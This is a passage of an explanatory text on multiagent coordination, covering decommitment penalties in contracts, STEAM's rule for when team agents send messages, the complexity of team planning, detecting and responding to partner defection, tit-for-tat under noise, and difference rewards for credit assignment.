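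Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the contractor leaves and 20 if the contractee leaves. Each will know its own outside offer when it decides, but not the other's, and the contractee decides first. If the contractee stays, the contractor leaves whenever its outside price is below 22.5, because that price plus the penalty is less than 52.5. The chance of this is 22.5 per cent.

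The contractee's choice is more complicated because it also depends on whether the contractor will leave. If someone offers the contractee 80, it can pay the penalty of 20 and keep 60, which is more than the contract price of 52.5. But if it stays, there is a 22.5 per cent chance that the contractor will leave, and the contractee could then accept the 80 and collect a penalty of 30. Staying is therefore worth 0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5, or about 65, so the contractee stays. It leaves only if its outside offer is above about 87.

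Even with this reluctance to leave, both do better than they would by waiting. The contractor's expected cost falls from 50 to about 46, and the contractee's expected income rises from 55 to about 62.

Reluctance can still be wasteful, because when both parties have to decide at the same time, they may keep a contract that each would have been better off paying to leave. The problem is smaller when they decide in turn, because the second party knows what the first has done and has no reason to wait. But then each party wants to be second, because if the other leaves, the second party can claim that it never wanted to leave and collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the parties exchange encrypted decisions and then the keys, so that neither can change its decision after seeing the other's.

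When one agent leaves a contract, its partner may find it worthwhile to leave another, and agents may repeatedly leave and remake the same contracts. Sandholm and Lesser propose penalties for leaving that rise with time. Agents can then try out a contract while the penalty is low, and the contract becomes more reliable as the work goes on. Mitsubishi applied such contracts to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

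If the possible outside offers are bounded, the parties can set the penalties high enough that nobody ever leaves, so a binding contract is a special case of this kind. The main analysis assumes that both parties know how likely each outside offer is, that both are risk-neutral, and that a party that leaves will pay the penalty.

### When a message is worth sending

An agent that pays to leave a contract informs its partner by paying, but an agent in a team with one goal must decide separately whether to tell the others. Under the theory of joint commitment, an agent that finds the goal finished or impossible must try to make this mutually known. Tambe points out that this does not always require a message, since the others may have seen the same thing. Messages also take time and, in a military exercise, can give away a team's position.

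STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the cost of staying silent. Tambe uses four quantities, all measured for the team as a whole:

- B is the value of ending the joint activity in good order.
- Cc is the cost of sending a message.
- τ is the probability that the partners don't already know that the activity is over.
- Cmt is the cost of miscoordination if they don't know.

If the agent sends a message, everyone knows and the team gets B − Cc. If it stays silent, the team gets B with probability 1 − τ and B − Cmt with probability τ, which averages B − τ × Cmt. Sending is better when B − Cc is greater than B − τ × Cmt. B cancels out, which leaves the rule to send a message when

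τ × Cmt > Cc

Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the others don't know the attack is over. Miscoordination would reduce utility by 50, and sending a message would reduce it by 5. Staying silent would reduce utility by 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average, so the pilot sends the message. If the probability were 0.05, staying silent would reduce utility by only 2.5 on average, and the pilot would say nothing.

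In good visibility, STEAM's pilots do not announce that they have passed a point on their route, because the others have probably noticed and little depends on it. They do announce enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them too, because the consequences would be severe if they hadn't. When only one agent is left in the team, τ is zero and the agent stops sending messages.

The same reasoning applies to starting a joint activity. STEAM agents exchange requests and confirmations only if the probability that the team is not yet jointly committed, times the penalty for starting without a joint commitment, exceeds the penalty for communicating. An agent estimates this probability from its own recent activity. If the whole team has just finished one joint task and only one next task is possible, the others have probably moved on to it too. If the agent picked the task at random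 from several equally good ones, the others may have picked a different one.

These estimates are rough. STEAM uses only the values low, medium and high, and the designer supplies the costs. To estimate τ, an agent assumes that teammates in the same place can see whatever it sees. Two agents may also reach different estimates of whether they are jointly committed. One may start work too early and have to stop to complete the exchange when the others' messages arrive. Another may wait for messages that nobody will send and have to catch up later.

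Often, an agent isn't sure that the commitment has ended at all. A tank near the route may or may not be a threat. If the pilot ends the flight plan unnecessarily, the team pays a false-alarm cost, Cn. Let δ be the probability that the commitment really has ended. Announcing the end is better than silence when

δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn

With δ = 0.5, a false-alarm loss of 20 and the other numbers as before, the left side is 0.5 × 0.3 × 50 = 7.5. The right side is 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, so the announcement isn't worth making.

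As a third option, STEAM lets an agent warn the others of a threat to the commitment without ending it. A warning carries no loss from false alarms but is somewhat less useful than a definite announcement. Suppose this difference is worth 2. The warning's loss is then 5 + 2 = 7, which is less than the average loss of 7.5 from silence. If the loss of 2 arises only when the commitment really has ended, the warning's average loss is 6, so warning is better than silence in both cases.

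The best choice depends on how sure the agent is. The table gives the average cost of each option, counting the loss of 2 in every case:

| Probability that the commitment has ended | Silence | Warning | Announcing the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 7 | 5 |

With these numbers, the agent should stay silent below a probability of about 0.47, give a warning between 0.47 and 0.9, and announce the end above 0.9.

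STEAM's agents also send a warning when they fail in their own role. If a team can succeed with only one member doing its part, each member's failure threatens a larger team less, so STEAM lowers δ as team size increases.

### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

Tambe tested the rule by comparing three teams of four helicopter pilots, all using the same cost estimates. The balanced team followed the rule, the cautious team always sent a message, and the reckless team sent messages only when the cost of miscoordination was high.

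Tambe ran the Attack mission under six conditions. The first was normal. In the second, the whole team could hear radio messages that usually reached only the commander. The third kept the shared radio but raised the penalty for sending messages, and the fourth also made it less important for the pilots to attack at the same moment. The fifth was normal except for poor visibility, and the sixth also let the company choose to halt at certain points on the way.

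The balanced team completed the mission under all six conditions. It sent fewer messages when sending them had greater drawbacks or when others were likely to know already. In poor visibility, the pilots began announcing points on their route because they could no longer assume the others had noticed. When the company could choose to halt, the pilots also sent messages to agree on whether to halt or fly on.

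The cautious team also completed every mission, but with 10 to 20 times as many messages. It did not send fewer when each message became a greater burden. The total burden grew with team size. Tambe ran each team on a single computer, where the cautious team could not run in real time with more than six pilots in Attack or seven in Transport.

The reckless team sent the fewest messages but failed in Attack. In the normal condition, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent one message that the others needed. The others were unlikely to know the information already, but the reckless pilots stayed silent because the harm from omitting the message was only medium. Under the balanced rule, pilots send messages in such cases because the rule multiplies the harm by the likelihood that the others don't know. With the shared radio, the reckless team reached the battle position,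 but its members were then stranded there because other messages weren't sent.

In one Transport scenario, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team used. Tambe takes this as a sign that the balanced team could have sent fewer. When he changed the scenario so that the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, the balanced team still carried out the mission properly, but the reckless team did not.

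The cautious team sent more messages in phases with more joint activity (a correlation of 0.80), but for the balanced team the correlation was slightly negative (−0.34), because it did not communicate while the joint work was going smoothly.

### How free communication simplifies the problem

The experiments show that STEAM's rule beats always sending and nearly never sending, but not how close it comes to the best possible rule. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, built a general model to answer this. The model, COM-MTDP for short, extends the POMDP from one agent to a team that can send messages. At each step:

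1. Each agent makes its own observation of the world.
2. Each agent chooses a message or stays silent, and receives the others' messages.
3. Each agent chooses an action.
4. The team receives a single reward, less the cost of the messages, and the world changes.

An agent remembers everything it has seen and heard. One policy maps this history to a message, and another maps it to an action. The best policies have the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. A message adds no reward by itself, so it is useful only if it leads to better actions later.

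If sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, the agents should share every observation. Agents that share everything can work out what each of them would have known and done under any other arrangement, including one with silence or lies, and then do the same, so they can always get at least as much reward. Planning for the team is then an ordinary POMDP, with a single agent that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions.

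This makes planning much easier, at least in theory. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, for example with its square or cube. The time needed may still grow exponentially.

A planner for a lone agent can work with limited memory because it can consider one history at a time. Suppose the agent makes one of two observations at each step. After 20 steps, it could have any of more than a million histories. The planner can follow one of them to the end, note how much reward is possible there, and then go back and try another. This works because the best action after one history doesn't depend on what the agent would do after another.

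When two agents can't talk freely, agent A doesn't know what agent B has seen. A's best action therefore depends on what B would do after each history B might have had, and B's best action depends on A's choices in the same way. The planner has to fit the two complete policies together, and each may have millions of entries.

Without free communication, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. According to Goldman and Zilberstein's *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2008), researchers generally believe that solving NEXP-complete problems takes double-exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. When n is 6, 2ⁿ is 64, and 2 to the power of 64 is about 18 billion billion.

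The difficulty also depends on what the agents can see. Pynadath and Tambe consider four cases:

| Cost of messages | Each agent sees the whole state | The agents' observations together reveal the state | Even together, the observations leave some doubt | The agents see nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Messages may have a cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
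| Messages are free | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Messages make no difference in the first and last columns, because the agents all know the same things. In the two middle columns, agents know different things, as the drivers in the convoy did, and free communication removes the extra difficulty of having a partner. It makes the problem easier still if extra sensors let the agents work out the state by pooling their observations.

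A designer could make the problem easier by switching off all the sensors, which would move it to the last column, but the team would probably perform worse. Even a polynomial-time problem can be too large to solve in practice, since the number of possible states may be enormous. Most real teams belong in the second row because sending messages usually uses some resources.

One way to limit messages is to plan for periods of silence. In Goldman and Zilberstein's method, agents follow separate plans for a while, exchange everything they know, and then receive new plans. A program computes the plans and when the agents should next communicate. This takes polynomial time if each agent only has to reach its own goal state between exchanges. The result may fall short of the best joint policy because the program works out each agent's plan separately. If a designer already has good individual plans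 and supplies them, the program only has to compute when the agents should communicate.

### How close the simple rules come to the best one

Pynadath and Tambe tested the message rules on a small problem with two helicopters, Escort and Transport, flying across enemy territory to the same destination. An enemy radar lies somewhere on the way. Transport has to fly low at half its normal speed to avoid the radar, while Escort can fly normally and destroy it on reaching it. Once Transport knows that the radar is gone, it can fly at full speed. The team earns a reward for each time step a helicopter spends at the destination, so arriving late reduces the total reward.

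The only question is whether Escort should tell Transport that it has destroyed the radar. Pynadath and Tambe varied the cost of the message from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They also varied how easily Transport could see the destruction for itself, from never to always. This gave 121 versions of the problem. In each version, they computed the expected reward of several policies:

- a policy based on Jennings's work, in which Escort always sends the message;
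- a silent policy, in which it never does;
- STEAM's rule, with the cost of miscoordination set to low or to medium;
- a locally optimal policy, in which Escort makes the best decision it can at the moment it destroys the radar.

The locally optimal policy works out the team's expected reward with the message and without it, and sends the message if the difference is not negative. To do this, it has to consider every possible course of events before and after that moment. STEAM's rule is a rough version of the same comparison, in which three fixed numbers replace all these possibilities. The table gives the expected reward that the other policies lose compared with the locally optimal one:

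| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always send (Jennings) | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never send | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always sending was worst when the message carried a high penalty and Transport could easily see the destruction itself. At the extreme, Transport always sees the destruction and the team loses 1 by sending a useless message, which accounts for the largest loss. Never sending was worst in the opposite case. Jennings had found that agents wasted less effort if they reported problems. Pynadath and Tambe confirm that reporting is better than silence in a wide range of conditions, but not when messages carry a high penalty and the partner is likely to find out anyway.

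STEAM mostly followed whichever of these two policies was better, so with the low setting it lost less than half as much on average. It did worst near the points where it switched from one to the other. With the medium setting, it also sent too many messages when they carried a high penalty and Transport was unlikely to see the destruction. Tambe had noticed excess messages in a more realistic helicopter mission and had treated them as an exception.

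The main cause is that STEAM either always or never sends the message in a given version of the problem, while the best decision also depends on where the helicopters are. If Transport still has a long way to go, flying at full speed saves so much time that even a message that carries a large penalty is worth sending. The message saves little if Transport is almost there.

In many versions, the locally optimal policy sometimes leaves Transport uninformed, so the two helicopters do not reach mutual belief that the radar is gone. Pynadath and Tambe conclude that in those versions, aiming for mutual belief, as the theory of joint commitment requires, is not the best policy.

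The best of all possible policies, found by exhaustive search, earned on average only 0.011 more than the locally optimal policy, and at most 0.120 more. Each search took over 150 minutes, while computing the locally optimal policy took less than 5 seconds. In larger problems, even the locally optimal policy may take too long to compute, and STEAM's rule, which needs only one multiplication and one comparison, could be the better choice.

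When Transport was likely to see the destruction, the best policy overall had Escort wait one step before deciding whether to send a message. Escort can't see whether Transport is flying low, but it can tell from how far Transport has moved. If Transport has sped up, it must know about the radar, and no message is needed. If it is still slow, Escort sends the message. The search found this inference without anyone having programmed it into Escort.

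These results cover a single message in one small scenario, and assume that messages are always true and both helicopters receive the same reward. Without a shared reward, an agent may do better by hiding what it knows. In Sandholm and Lesser's example, suppose the contractor has found an outside price of 10 and intends to leave, while the contractee has an outside offer of 80. If the contractee knows the contractor's plan, it stays and collects the penalty of 30, so the contractor pays 40 in all. If the contractee is sure that the contractor will stay, it leaves first and pays the contractor a penalty of 20, which leaves the contractor 10 ahead after paying the outside price. The contractor therefore gains 50 by concealing its plan to leave.

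## Judging that a partner has defected

A contractor that gains by hiding its plan to leave won't announce it, so its partner has to judge by what the contractor does. The first sign is usually a missing contribution, which can have causes other than defection.

Suppose Fiona and Alan, the two farmers, have agreed to help each other one day a week, and one week Alan doesn't come. He may have defected. But he may also have mixed up the days, his cart may have broken on the way, or it may have rained and he thought the agreement covered only dry days.

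These causes produce different patterns over time. Errors happen at random. Inability causes several misses in a row, because a cart stays broken until somebody mends it. A partner who reads the agreement differently misses every wet day and no dry ones, and a defector misses whenever doing so is to its advantage. Fiona can't see a pattern after a single miss, though, and she needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. A reminder may prevent another error and a conversation can clear up a misunderstanding, but punishment won't help if the cart is broken.

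### Counting misses

Fiona's problem is a small case of goal inference, with only two hypotheses. Suppose she starts with a 5 per cent probability that Alan is a defector, who would miss any given week with probability 0.9. A cooperator would miss it with probability 0.1, for one of the innocent reasons. After one miss, Bayes' rule gives

P(defector | miss) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

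A second miss raises the probability to 0.81 and a third to 0.97. The arithmetic is simpler in odds, which start at 1 to 19. Each miss multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each week Alan comes divides them by 9. A week he comes therefore cancels a week he misses, and the probability depends only on the difference between the number of misses and the number of weeks he came.

Like the kitchen robot's estimate, this one assumes independent observations, but a cart that is broken this week will probably still be broken next week. Suppose a cooperator who missed one week misses the next with probability 0.8 instead of 0.1. Two misses in a row then give a probability of only 0.35 that the partner has defected. An agent whose model ignores lasting problems like a broken cart will accuse partners who are unable to do their part.

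### How sure to be before accusing

Let A be the cost of accusing a partner who is in fact cooperating, and L the loss from tolerating one who has defected. If p is the probability of defection, an accusation costs (1 − p) × A on average, and tolerance costs p × L. Declaring a defection is better when p × L > (1 − p) × A, which is the same as

p > A / (A + L)

With A = 30 and L = 10, the threshold is 0.75. After one miss, Fiona's expected loss is about 20 if she accuses him and about 3 if she doesn't, so she waits. After two misses, the expected losses are 5.7 and 8.1, so she accuses him. If A were 10 and L were 30, the threshold would be 0.25 and she would accuse him after one miss.

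L covers only what Fiona would lose before she can decide again. If she reviews the arrangement every week, L is small and the threshold is high. A is harder to estimate because it includes whatever Alan does when he learns that she wrongly accused him.

### Three kinds of switching rule

A switching rule is a function from an agent's observations to the decision to stop cooperating with a partner. Fiona's is easy to apply because she can see whether Alan is in the field. In a video game, as in most real work, cooperation consists of many small moves, and none of them comes with a label. In 2017 and 2018, researchers built three kinds of rule for such settings. The agent stops cooperating when:

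- the partner departs from the agreed policy;
- the agent's own rewards fall short of what cooperation should bring;
- a trained detector gives a low probability that the partner is cooperating.

All three projects first used reinforcement learning to train a cooperative policy and a selfish one. Roughly, agents learned to cooperate when rewarded for the total score, and to act selfishly when rewarded only or mainly for their own.

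*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) tested the first kind of rule in Coins, a game in which two players pick up coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The strictest version of the rule, Grim, turns selfish permanently as soon as the partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made. Two Grim agents averaged 2 points each, no better than two selfish agents, while two agents that always cooperated averaged 68. Grim did badly because trained policies never match exactly, and it treated every unexpected move as a defection.

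Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule measures how much the partner gains by departing from the policy. When the partner makes an unexpected move, the agent simulates the game many times from both that move and the expected one. It adds the difference in the partner's average score to a running debit. On average, a harmless detour adds nothing to the debit, but taking the wrong coin increases it. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent acts selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

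Two such agents averaged 63 points each. Against a selfish partner, the agent scored 16 points less than a selfish agent would have in its place, while an agent that always cooperated scored 58 less. The rule works if the partner has a different style of play, but not if it understands the agreement differently, because the rule relies on all cooperative policies being compatible and dividing the points in the same way.

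It also requires the agent to see its partner's moves. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, removed that requirement with a rule of the second kind. In their game Fishery, two agents on opposite sides of a lake can't see each other. Fish start young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so a cooperative agent leaves the young fish for its partner. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward stays above

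T = (1 − α) × R(CC) + α × R(CD)

R(CC) is the average reward when both agents cooperate, R(CD) is the agent's average reward when it cooperates and its partner defects, and α sets how lenient the agent is. If the two averages were 3 and 1 and α were 0.25, T would be 2.5. Cooperative pairs can have bad luck in a short game, so Peysakhovich and Lerer replaced R(CC) with a lower figure that nine out of ten simulated cooperative games exceeded. A more lenient agent makes fewer false accusations but misses more defectors.

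The agents cooperated with cooperators in Fishery and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. Peysakhovich and Lerer then compared the reward rule with the debit rule in a version of Pong, a simple tennis video game, in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. A partner who always cooperated did better than one who always defected, by 3.3 points under the reward rule and 2.6 under the debit rule.

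In a riskier version, scoring took 20 points from the other player, but only one time in ten, so the average harm was the same. A partner facing the reward rule did 5.7 points better by defecting, because the losses were too rare for the agent to react in time. Under the debit rule, which depends on the expected effect of each move, the partner still did 2.5 points better by cooperating.

Under the reward rule, an agent can also mistake a partner's bad luck for defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of someone who divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that rarely does. If she picks the fairer die and it lands badly, an agent that looks only at its reward will count her as a defector. People in experiments also relied heavily on how the die fell to judge the person who chose it.

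For the third kind of rule, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained a neural network to judge how cooperative a partner is from a series of game images. The training games showed only fully cooperative and fully selfish play, but when the researchers tested the network on agents that mixed the two policies, its readings rose almost in proportion to the share of cooperation. Their agent uses the reading to mix its own two policies, aiming to be slightly more cooperative than its partner seems to be. As a result, two agents that started out selfish gradually reached full cooperation.

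A single reading may be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' game with apples and pears, for example, even a selfish player picks up its favourite fruit when that fruit is close, and so looks cooperative. The agent therefore moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new reading. In Fruit Gathering, a game in which players can use a beam to remove a rival for a while, it moved 2 per cent of the way. At that rate, if a partner switched from full cooperation to full defection, the agent would need about 34 correct readings to get halfway to the truth. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the partner changed its policy quickly.

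*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes a newer detector that doesn't need labelled examples. Its network learns which of a partner's possible actions would reduce the agent's own reward most. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it more than an equal share of the probability, which is 0.2 when there are five possible actions. The detector therefore tests for harm to the agent, which can occur without defection. For example, a driver who takes the last parking space harms the next driver without breaking any agreement.

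### Many partners and many rounds

Anyone who follows one of these rules will sometimes accuse an honest partner, and the risk grows with time. Suppose Fiona accuses anyone who misses two weeks in a row. An honest partner who misses one week in ten has only a 1 per cent chance of missing any particular pair of consecutive weeks. But the chance that he misses two in a row at some point is about 36 per cent over 50 weeks and 60 per cent over 100.

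Fiona does much better if she also counts the weeks in which he came. With a threshold of 0.75, she accuses him only when his misses outnumber his kept weeks by two. An honest partner's chance of ever reaching that point is (0.1/0.9)², or about 1.2 per cent, however long they work together, because his kept weeks soon far outnumber his misses.

With 100 honest partners, though, the chance of at least one false accusation is 71 per cent. Fiona could require misses to outnumber kept weeks by four, which would lower that chance to about 1.5 per cent. But catching a defector would then take five weeks on average, up from two and a half.

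*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies statistical tests of this kind to repeated games. The players agree how often each will choose each action, then keep testing whether the others' choices fit the agreement. When a test fails, everyone stops cooperating for good. To keep the chance of a false alarm among N players below γ, the test for each player must have a false-alarm chance of at most γ/N.

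One of their two tests works much like Fiona's full count, and its limit on false alarms holds for any number of rounds, but it assumes that a player who deviates does so in the same way throughout. Fiona's count has the same weakness. If Alan comes for 20 weeks and then stops, she won't accuse him until he has missed 22. The other test starts afresh with each block of rounds and handles deviations of any kind, but every block brings another chance of a false alarm, so there is no overall limit on them.

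A partner who knows the rule can stay just below the threshold. If Alan comes one week and stays at home the next, he does half of the work he promised, but his misses never outnumber his kept weeks, and Fiona's probability never rises above the original 5 per cent. A lone rover monitoring a faulty wheel has an easier task, because the wheel does not adjust its failures to the rover's threshold.

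Fiona considered only a defector who misses nine weeks in ten. If she instead looked for one who misses half the time, again starting from a 5 per cent probability of defection, her estimate would pass 75 per cent by the eighth week. Someone who missed 15 weeks in 100 would be much harder to tell from an honest partner. Capitaine and colleagues accept that their tests may overlook small deviations, because a player can gain very little from them.

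Checking a partner every round also takes time and effort. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) examines strategies that check a partner only occasionally after it has earned enough trust. These strategies promoted cooperation when agents were moderately likely to make mistakes, perhaps because an agent doesn't retaliate for mistakes it doesn't see.

### When both partners retaliate

If both agents retaliate against defection, an agent that wrongly concludes its partner has defected will retaliate, giving the partner a real defection to respond to. The best-known retaliatory strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It became famous for its success in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

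Suppose two tit-for-tat players each carry out the wrong action with a small probability. They cooperate until player A defects by mistake. In the next round B copies the defection while A cooperates, and in the round after that A copies B's defection while B cooperates. They keep taking turns defecting until one of them slips again, and that slip is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore cooperation.

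Let c be the long-run probability that a player cooperates. Each player cooperates either by correctly copying a cooperation or by wrongly copying a defection, so

c = (1 − ε) × c + ε × (1 − c)

This simplifies to ε × (1 − 2c) = 0, so c is one half for any ε above zero. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, credit Molander with showing in 1985 that even very rare errors undermine tit-for-tat. When c is one half, each player averages 2.25 per round instead of 3 under the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who choose at random earn the same average. Rarer errors only delay the decline. With ε = 0.01, a player cooperates with probability 0.91 in the tenth round and 0.57 in the hundredth.

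Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a partner defects, which can end the retaliation that a mistaken defection sets off. If each player forgives one defection in three and 1 per cent of moves are errors, each cooperates about 97 per cent of the time. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that suitable generous strategies always restore mutual cooperation after an error.

A partner can also forgive too often. A player who defects once gains 2, then loses 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability g, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − g). When g is above one third, that loss is less than 2, so the player gains on average from an occasional defection.

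Another repair, contrite tit-for-tat, requires the player who made the mistake to accept retaliation. If A defects by accident, B retaliates once, A doesn't hit back, and both then cooperate again. With ε = 0.01, each player cooperates about 98 per cent of the time, and a deliberate defector gets no free chances. But this works only if A knows it made a mistake. If A cooperated and B misread the move, B retaliates, A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, and a cycle of retaliation begins.

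Several other strategies also recover from mistakes:

- Tit-for-two-tats, which *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes as more tolerant, retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner can therefore defect every other round without punishment, as Alan did.
- Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. After a slip, both players defect once and then cooperate. Against a permanent defector, it offers cooperation every second round.
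- Forgiver is a strategy for games in which the players move in turn. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that it recovers from an accidental defection in three rounds there, while neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay-lose-shift corrects errors.

All these strategies forgive by a fixed formula, whoever the partner is. Mahadew and Shock's agent instead estimates whether its partner meant to defect. It knows how often actions go wrong, treats the partner's intention as a hidden state, and learns how that intention responds to earlier rounds.

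This agent did better against tit-for-tat than one that took every action at face value, until errors reached 25 per cent, when the two did about equally well. Cooperation was less stable when two copies of the agent played each other for 5,000 rounds. They cooperated more than the simpler agents when 5 per cent of actions went wrong, and about as much at 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, they both cooperated in only a quarter of the rounds and scored less than the simpler agents. When one copy wrongly judged that the other had defected and retaliated, the other saw a real defection and lowered its estimate of its partner, so both lost trust.

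Mahadew and Shock also derive how many defections in h rounds an agent should put down to error:

k = ½ × (h + ln(pʰ / (1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)), rounded down

Here p is the probability that a willing partner is still willing one round later. For 10 rounds, with p = 0.98 and ε = 0.05, the answer is 5. The formula compares a willing partner with one who intends to defect every time, so an agent using this test alone would again mistake Alan's alternation for bad luck. The result depends heavily on p. If p is 0.93, the chance that a partner stays willing for all 10 rounds is only 48 per cent, so hostility becomes the more likely explanation even though the agent recognises errors just as well.

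### Responses between silence and exclusion

Fiona has had only two options so far, to accuse Alan or to do nothing. Milder responses need less certainty because they do less harm to an honest partner. Suppose her options have these costs for her:

| Response | If Alan is cooperating | If Alan has defected |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Warn him | 2 | 5 |
| Stop helping him for two weeks | 8 | 3 |
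| End the partnership | 30 | 0 |

Doing nothing has the lowest average loss when the probability that Alan has defected is below 0.29. A warning is best from 0.29 to 0.75, a limited punishment from 0.75 to 0.88, and ending the partnership above that. So Fiona would warn Alan after one miss (0.32), stop helping for two weeks after two (0.81), and end the partnership after three (0.97). If she could only do nothing or end the partnership, she would end it after two misses.

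She could first ask Alan what happened, which is the quickest way to find out whether he read the agreement differently. But if he says that his cart broke, and every defector would say the same, her probability that he defected stays at 0.32. She could then ask to see the cart. If 8 in 10 honest partners could show her a broken one but only 2 in 10 defectors could, seeing it lowers the probability to 0.11. If he can't show her one, the probability rises to 0.65.

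A warning lets an agent object without defecting itself. *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment in which human players who could see each other's faces reacted to a defection with visible contempt and sadness. Anonymous players did not react as sharply and often remained stuck in mutual defection.

The partner can also repair the damage. Under Peysakhovich and Lerer's reward rule, an agent cooperates again once its average reward is back above the threshold, so a partner can speed this up by giving it something extra. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". If the partner gives up less than it gained by defecting, though, it still benefits from having defected. In the simulations in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, when agents had no way to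 apologise, the most successful strategy was usually to cooperate until someone broke the agreement and then take revenge. If the partner can't do its part, the group can give the job to another agent without deciding who was to blame, as STEAM's helicopter pilots did.

Telling the group protects other members from a defector, but it also makes a false accusation more harmful. One report can also be mistaken for several. If three neighbours each repeat Fiona's story of one missed week, and a fourth counts their reports as separate misses, he will put the probability that Alan is a defector at 0.97 instead of 0.32. Reputations can be wrong even without gossip. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* models groups in which willing members sometimes fail to help because they lack the resources, and observers sometimes mistake a defection for cooperation.

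A limited punishment should take more from the partner than it gained by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one round of mutual defection lowers the partner's payoff by 2, which only cancels the gain from a single defection, while two rounds leave it worse off than if it had cooperated. The punisher also loses 2 per round, and in a larger group, an agent that punishes by withholding contributions to a shared pool hurts innocent members too. A persistent defector can exploit the agent again each time the agent resumes cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

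Exclusion stops these repeated losses. But an agent that excludes a partner also stops receiving evidence about it, so if the accusation was wrong, the agent is unlikely to find out.

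## Weighing consequences for the group

Fiona chose her response to Alan by what she would lose under each option. If the two of them ran one farm, she would have to consider what the farm as a whole would lose. Designers can train artificial agents to do this with a shared reward, a number that measures how well the team did and is the same for every member.

A shared reward removes conflicts of interest, but an agent can't tell from it what its own action contributed. Suppose three drones are protecting a village from a wildfire. Drone 1 saves six houses in the west. Drones 2 and 3 both spray the east side, where either could have saved all four houses alone. Each drone receives a reward of 10, one for each house saved, so drone 2 doesn't learn that its water made no difference. If the wind turns and drone 1 saves only three houses, drone 2's reward falls to 7, although it did the same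 thing as before.

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A lone drone may also struggle to tell which of its own actions helped, but its reward doesn't depend on what any teammates did.

### What one agent adds

The difference reward of an agent i is the group's value minus the value the group would have had without i's action:

D(i) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

z is what everyone did, z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i's contribution, and G is the group's value, here the number of houses saved. Without drone 1, the team would have saved only the four houses in the east, so drone 1's difference reward is 10 − 4 = 6. Drones 2 and 3 each get 10 − 10 = 0, because either one would have saved the east side without the other.

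Suppose drone 2 now flies south instead and saves two more houses there:

| | Drones 2 and 3 both in the east | Drone 2 in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Houses saved | 10 | 12 |
| Difference reward of drone 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| Difference reward of drone 2 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Difference reward of drone 3 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 12 − 8 = 4 |

The move raised drone 2's reward by 2 and the group's value by 2. The two always rise together, because what the group would have done without drone 2 doesn't depend on what drone 2 does. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) lists this as one of two useful properties of difference rewards. The other is that they remove much of the noise that other agents create. When the wind turns and drone 1 saves fewer houses, both terms of drone 2's difference reward fall by the same amount, so the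 reward doesn't change.

Each difference reward is calculated as if the other agents' actions stay the same. If drones 2 and 3 both respond to their difference reward of zero by flying south, the four houses in the east burn and the total falls to 8. The method also works poorly when a task needs two agents at once. A drone that arrives alone earns nothing, just as if it had stayed away, so it doesn't learn that arriving was half of what the task needed.

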